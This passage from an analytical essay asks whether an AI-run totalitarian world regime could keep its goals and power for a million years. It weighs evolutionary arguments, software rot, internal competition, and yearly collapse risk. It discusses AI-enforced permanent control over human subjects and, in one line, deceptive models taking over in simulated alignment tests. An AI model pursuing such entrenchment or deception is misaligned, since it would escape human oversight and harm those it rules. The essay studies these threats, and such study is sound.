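Natural disasters are a smaller problem for a regime that can store spare parts, software and records all over the world. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. A regime facing the same risk each century would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving such events for a million years.

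AI systems should survive natural threats better than humans. They do not catch biological diseases. Asteroids and giant eruptions threaten humans worldwide mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but computers could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. In one to two billion years the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, and to last beyond that, a regime would have to move to other solar systems. Finnveden and colleagues think it could keep the same goals there by sending error-corrected copies.

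Spreading across many sites protects a regime from local disasters, much as a wide geographic range protects a genus. It gives less protection against a fault that every site shares. The regime could use several AI designs so that one fault would be less likely to disable them all, but it would then have to make sure that the designs had the same goals and interpreted them the same way.

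## Whether opponents, subjects or internal decay would undo such a regime

A regime that kept its goals intact could still lose power. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how a global totalitarian state could be permanent if its subjects kept evolving. He called his argument an intuition that could easily be wrong. The replies weaken his argument but don't refute all of it.

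### Miller's dilemma

The argument has four steps:

1. A totalitarian regime and the people it oppresses have conflicting interests.
2. In nature, lasting conflicts of interest almost always lead to arms races, in which each side evolves answers to the other's adaptations. Predators and prey do this, as do parasites and hosts, males and females, and parents and offspring.
3. An AI that rules with fixed values and priorities can't answer its subjects' new tricks. Sooner or later some of the tricks will work, and its control will slip.
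4. An AI that changes its values and priorities might evolve faster than its subjects, but then its goals are not permanent.

So the regime is either too rigid to survive or too changeable to count as permanent.

Human rulers would also evolve. Parents pass on a random half of their genes to each child, so a dictator's descendants soon differ from the founder. Miller thinks this almost always disrupts a dynasty's plans within a few generations. AI rulers could avoid this problem, but he doubts that an AI able to redesign itself would keep the same values for thousands of years.

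### Subjects who evolve slowly

Conflict does not always produce an arms race. The worm experiments showed that an evolving enemy can destroy a population that adapts too slowly, but opposing pressures from several rivals can also hold a trait in place. One side may also be too far ahead for a race to occur. One commenter on the forum suggested that humans and other mammals are not coevolving in any way that matters, and that AI might leave humans behind in the same way.

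Human evolution is slow compared with software. If defiance has a heritability of 0.4 and the parents of each generation are 0.1 standard deviations more defiant than average, then by the breeder's equation average defiance rises by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one standard deviation would take 25 generations, or about 700 years, during which the regime could update its surveillance thousands of times. A million years is about 36,000 generations, so Miller is right that biology matters on that scale, but the regime would have plenty of warning.

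Selection might also favour obedience, because young rebels leave fewer children if the regime imprisons or kills them. The rebels take the risks of a revolt, but its success also frees the people who stayed at home. Selection would therefore favour quiet evasion, such as hiding food from officials, more readily than open revolt.

Ideas are a more immediate threat than genes. People can copy a method of avoiding surveillance within days, and opponents with good AI might find new methods as fast as the regime could block them. Miller's arms race is therefore most plausible between a regime and opponents with similar technology. A population without that technology probably could not keep up.

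### Docile subjects and rebel cells

Forum readers suggested several ways a regime could interfere with its subjects' evolution. It could use genetic engineering to make people more submissive, or sterilise everyone and decide who had children, which would replace natural selection with selective breeding. Mind-reading technology might expose plots before they started, and a ruler who did not age would not need to plan for a succession.

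Miller asked what the rulers would gain from maintaining a population of docile humans, since it would be simpler to automate any labour they wanted. This is a good objection if a regime only wants its subjects' labour, but some regimes might want worshippers or obedient citizens for their own sake.

Another reader compared oppressed humans with farm animals, which humans might be able to control permanently. Miller replied that people will eventually find ways to grow meat without raising animals. He concluded that an AI regime would likewise find a substitute for whatever it got from humans, so the danger would be extinction rather than permanent oppression. That may be true, but it doesn't support his original argument, because the animals in his example don't escape by evolving better resistance, and a regime without subjects would have no arms race with them.

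Multicellular organisms are a more encouraging example for a regime that hopes to be permanent. They have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although cells mutate and some escape this control by becoming cancerous. One forum reader argued that controlling cells has not become harder over time and may have become easier.

Cancer still persists, and no single body has to control its cells for very long. Each new animal usually starts from one fertilised egg, which leaves its parents' tumours behind, so the lineage lasts by repeatedly starting again. A regime could imitate this by resetting its AI systems to a tested state, but it couldn't do the same with its human subjects unless it completely controlled their births and upbringing.

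### Fixed goals and changing methods

A regime could change its methods without changing its goals, but in his dilemma Miller treats the two as if they had to change together. A regime could keep the aim of enforcing one religion, for example, while replacing its weapons, police and surveillance. Miller compares a rigid AI to a cheetah that can't adapt to gazelles' new ways of escaping, but his example suggests that goals and methods can change separately, since cheetahs could evolve better ways of hunting and still hunt gazelles. Animals have likewise evolved new limbs using cell processes that hardly changed.

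In the forum discussion, Miller pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party had stayed in power while its policies changed dramatically, from Mao's central control of the economy to Deng's liberalisation and Xi's nationalism. Another reader objected that he was underplaying famines, purges and labour camps, and that the party's logic of unlimited power had never changed. They disagreed sharply about the party's record, but both described an organisation that kept power by changing its policies. It has done so for only a few decades, so the case shows that this is possible but not that it can last.

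A weaker form of the dilemma remains, because some goals rule out useful methods. A regime that exists to ban a technology can't use it, even against opponents who do. A regime that wants only to stay in power can use any method, but then it has locked in little besides its own rule. Changing methods can also alter a regime's goals by accident, for example when it retrains its AI systems for a new task. How much a regime can adapt without changing its goals is therefore a practical question about AI that an evolutionary argument can't settle in advance.

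### How old systems decay

Opponents might not need to do anything if the regime decayed by itself. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) points out that some kinds of system grow and improve while others decay. Whole biospheres and industries with many competing firms accumulate innovations. But organisms age, empires fall, legal systems become tangled, and software becomes harder to change until its owners replace it.

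Adaptation can cause decay, as it does in software. Programmers add features and adjust a system to new hardware and customers. These changes are often haphazard, and they link parts that used to be independent, so the next change requires more repairs elsewhere.

A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose that each part has k others linked to it, and that a change to one part forces a change in each of the others with probability q. The expected number of parts that programmers must change is

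1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1 / (1 − kq)

as long as kq is below 1. If q is 0.1, a change involves an average of two parts when k = 5, five parts when k = 8 and ten parts when k = 9. At k = 10 the sum has no limit, so one change could require repairs throughout the system.

Programmers can restructure old software to remove some of the links. Governments occasionally do something similar with law, as when the Roman emperor Justinian had the legal code simplified. Hanson thinks restructuring helps large software systems only for a time, and that their owners almost always discard them in the end.

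*Why Does Software Rot?* responds to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who offered the open-source software behind the internet as a counterexample. Companies such as Google and Apple rely on this software, and it has stayed useful through many changes. Open-source projects may last because many people can copy, test and replace their parts, which makes them more like an open industry than one firm's product.

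People can also mistake neglect for decay. A reader of Hanson's blog ran an office email system called ALL-IN-1 for about ten years, while the hardware, the operating system and most of the users changed. It kept working because somebody paid for the upkeep, and it ended when its maker stopped investing. A regime with enough resources might preserve itself the same way, as long as it kept paying for the upkeep.

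The other examples are hard to apply to a world regime. Hanson later cited a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found that ancient states became more vulnerable with age. But those states had foreign enemies and mortal rulers, so we can't infer from their history how a state with neither would age. He also cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die in a given year. This is consistent with Van Valen's law, and it means that a system can become slow and inflexible without becoming more likely to collapse.

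Hanson suggests that most species suit fairly stable environments and may slowly decay, while a few that suit varied and changing environments stay flexible. If he is right, living fossils such as tadpole shrimps should have lost some of their capacity to change, which nobody has tested. They have survived anyway, because their pools did not require much change. Such decay is fatal only when the surroundings require an adaptation that the system can no longer make.

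### Competition inside a world regime

Hanson leaves open whether a world government would be more like an organism or an open industry. A regime with one set of goals and no possible successor looks more like an organism or a single firm. It could still try to get the benefits of an industry by having provinces or teams of AI systems compete to carry out its aims, then copying the winners' methods everywhere. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson observes that governments often use competition at smaller scales.

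*A Governance Innovation Crisis* distinguishes two ways for a culture to stay adapted. In what Hanson calls dumb evolution, cultures vary, some fail, and others take their place. This process needs enough variety, selection and change. In managed evolution, a culture deliberately pursues a goal that keeps it adapted, which requires very competent government. Hanson thinks the world now has too little variety and selection for dumb evolution and no proven form of government for managed evolution.

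A permanent regime would have to rely on managed evolution, at least for its central institutions, but its founders' goals might not suit that method. A regime that aimed to settle space would reward useful knowledge and working machines, while one that aimed to preserve a founder's reputation would reward officials who hid bad news.

Hanson's proposal, futarchy, comes close to a regime with fixed goals and changing methods. People choose measures of success, then use betting markets to choose the policies that traders expect to raise them. In *A Virtuous Governance Cycle*, he argues that such a system could replace itself with a better one, as long as the new system kept the same measures and the means of paying out bets. He contrasts this with the United States, which has kept roughly its original form of democracy, although he considers parliamentary systems more competent.

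One of his readers asked what would stop a world government from corrupting the mechanism once it had no competitors. This is a serious problem for any internal contest, because nobody outside a world regime could punish it for choosing the wrong measure, whereas a firm that judges its products badly loses customers to other firms. Contestants would learn to score well even when this didn't serve the regime's aims, much as deceptive models took over in simulations of AI alignment tests. The regime might also have to suppress its most successful contestants to keep them from becoming rivals, which would weaken the incentive to succeed.

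Contests within the regime would be better at improving methods than at correcting mistakes at the top. Hanson expects more competent government to make some places much better adapted and others much worse, and he thinks this variation would help in the long run. But it can help only if badly run places can fail while others carry on, and a single world regime would have no better-run neighbour to take over if it failed.

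Hanson returned to the subject in an October 2026 post, *Directed Culture Trials*, warning that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. A permanent regime would also have to solve this problem, unless it could arrange a world in which it hardly needed to adapt.

### How one power could end competition

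In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines when that might be possible and defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

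Three conditions could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad results. Separate states could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each state could safely ignore its competitors. Assadi combines them in a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

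With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the bound is about 34 per cent. The formula assumes that competition is certain to determine the future if none of the conditions holds. A world government would make it possible to stop competition but would not guarantee it, since the government might rule badly or collapse.

A country might gain control of the world through much faster economic growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure seems too high. Britain's economy grew by a factor about 17 times that of the rest of the world, and the same relative growth from a 15 per cent share would give about 76 per cent. AI might produce a larger gap, but several countries might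 also accelerate together.

Economic dominance might not be enough to defeat every opponent. A coalition with 5 per cent of the world economy could hold out against the other 95 per cent if it had nuclear weapons. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might conquer the others without being much richer.

Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that no organism has included all other life, except perhaps when life first began. But the technology needed to govern the whole world did not exist for most of history, so past failures are weak evidence about a state with advanced AI. Assadi also notes that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a small part of the time that Earth remains habitable.

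### Small niches and world dominance

Most living fossils have a fairly narrow way of life, as tadpole shrimps do in temporary pools and *Latimeria* does on deep slopes. They do not have to control what happens elsewhere. *Latimeria* could persist while mammals spread across the continents, but a world regime would fail in its aim if a rival took over a continent.

A lineage can also survive the loss of most of its populations, because the remaining ones, perhaps in only a few ponds or islands, can carry on its form. A defeated regime might likewise survive as a small state or a hidden archive of its goals, but it would no longer rule, so dominance is harder to preserve than existence.

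Living fossils and a world regime also differ in the number of attempts. Of the 36,000 invented genera in the earlier example of survivorship bias, about 50 lasted for 100 million years. A biologist could study those 50, but a genus chosen at random at the start had only about a 1 in 700 chance of being one of them. A particular world regime is one attempt, so its prospects are like those of the randomly chosen genus.

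However, there could be many attempts to establish such a regime over a long future. If each had a 1 per cent chance of producing a lasting regime, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 63 per cent. A successful regime could then prevent further attempts. This is a reason to take even an unlikely kind of regime seriously, provided that humanity survives the failures and people keep trying.

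Species may escape their enemies for a time, but no living fossil or other species has removed all its rivals and prevented new ones from appearing. A world regime could try to do both by disarming other states and controlling who can build advanced AI. If it succeeded, much of the evidence about survival among evolving competitors would no longer apply to it.

### The yearly risk of collapse

The risk of collapse adds up over the years in the same way as the risk of replacing AI systems. If a regime has a chance p of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting T years is

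(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT)

For an even chance of survival, pT must be about 0.693. Over a million years, the yearly risk must therefore average no more than about one in 1.4 million. The table gives this limit for various periods.

| Period | For an even chance of lasting | For a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 95,000 |
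| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million |

By biological standards, these risks are not especially low. The average marine genus lasts about 27 million years, which implies a yearly extinction risk of roughly one in 27 million. But a genus persists as long as some of its members survive somewhere, while the regime would have to stay in control.

Nobody could confirm from experience that a regime was safe enough. If it lasted 1,000 years without collapsing, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its yearly risk of collapse had been below about one in 330. Showing by survival alone that the risk was below one in 1.4 million would take more than four million years.

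### A regime with foreign rivals

Miller's dilemma is strongest when the regime has foreign rivals. Those rivals can develop weapons and AI outside its control, so the regime could not safely stop developing its own. It would also face pressure to use whatever systems competed best, even if those systems followed its founders' goals less closely.

In the AI-run society Assadi describes, digital minds would be easy to copy and modify, so competition could favour those that worked harder, concentrated better or feared failure more. They might lose traits that did not help them compete, as whales lost their feet. A regime would risk defeat if it refused to make such changes, but accepting them might change its goals.

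A regime with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing to a foreign rival would have an even chance of lasting 693 years and practically no chance of lasting a million years. To last that long, it would have to remove its rivals or make them almost harmless.

If defence were much easier than attack, a regime's rivals could be almost harmless even if it never conquered them. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, whom farmers could not reach until ocean navigation improved. Several regimes could coexist in this way, each keeping its own goals. But better ships eventually ended the islands' isolation, and some invention might also end the advantage of defence. The regime would have to monitor its rivals' research indefinitely, or hope that technology had reached its limits.

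Rival regimes might instead agree to limit competition and build machines to enforce the agreement, but they would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide a flaw in software for checking whether nuclear warheads were real. The winner's program looked harmless, but a state could have used it to pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, and so kept more weapons than it admitted. Better methods of checking software may reduce this danger, but if a treaty were meant to last a million years, someone would have a great deal of time to find a way round it.

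The regime might also defeat its rivals after a dangerous early period. Suppose this took 200 years, and the regime had a one in 500 chance of being defeated each year. The expected number of defeats would be 0.4, more than half of the 0.693 allowed for an even chance of lasting a million years. For the remaining 999,800 years, the risk from all causes would have to average less than one in 3.4 million per year.

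### A regime without foreign rivals

Removing every rival would make the regime safer from conquest, but it could have opposite effects on internal decay. With no foreign threat, officials would have less reason to govern well and could spend more effort fighting each other for wealth and influence. Hanson lists this among the dangers of global government. He also warns that such a government would be a single point of failure for the whole world, and that it would more easily suppress dissent and entrench itself.

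Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks stagnation could make a global totalitarian state more stable. Such a state could stop economic and scientific progress without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Its officials could also follow a simple rule against all change, which is easier than judging which changes might threaten the regime.

A regime that seldom changed its laws and software would be well protected against decay that comes from constant adaptation, because it would create fewer of the tangled links that make old systems inflexible. But subjects, diseases and the climate would go on changing, and equipment would wear out. There is also some evidence that changing direction is more dangerous for organisations that have survived a lot of competition, and that their managers overestimate how well they can do it. A regime that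 had just beaten every rival might have the same weakness when it faced a new kind of problem.

The regime would also have to be careful about expanding. Colonies in other solar systems would be hard to supervise, and Assadi describes a future in which settlers who devote everything to claiming more space gradually displace those who use resources for other purposes. A regime that spread to survive the death of the Sun could therefore create the kind of competitors it had removed on Earth. Keeping the same goals in every colony might prevent this, but only if no colony's goals drifted.

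Within a single world, the remaining risks would include revolts, coups, software faults, decay and natural disasters. If all five were equally likely to end the regime, each would have to stay below about one in seven million per year for the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Toby Ord's estimate for natural disasters, about one in a million per year, alone exceeds this limit, so the regime would have to withstand such disasters considerably better than its subjects could.

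Permanence may be more likely than these numbers imply if we are unsure which risks apply. Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that any world regime has a yearly risk of one in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI can reduce the risk to one in 10 million. The average of the two risks is about one in 1,100, and a regime facing that risk every year would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. But if the lower figure is correct, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, which makes the overall chance about 9 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that an exceptionally safe regime can exist.
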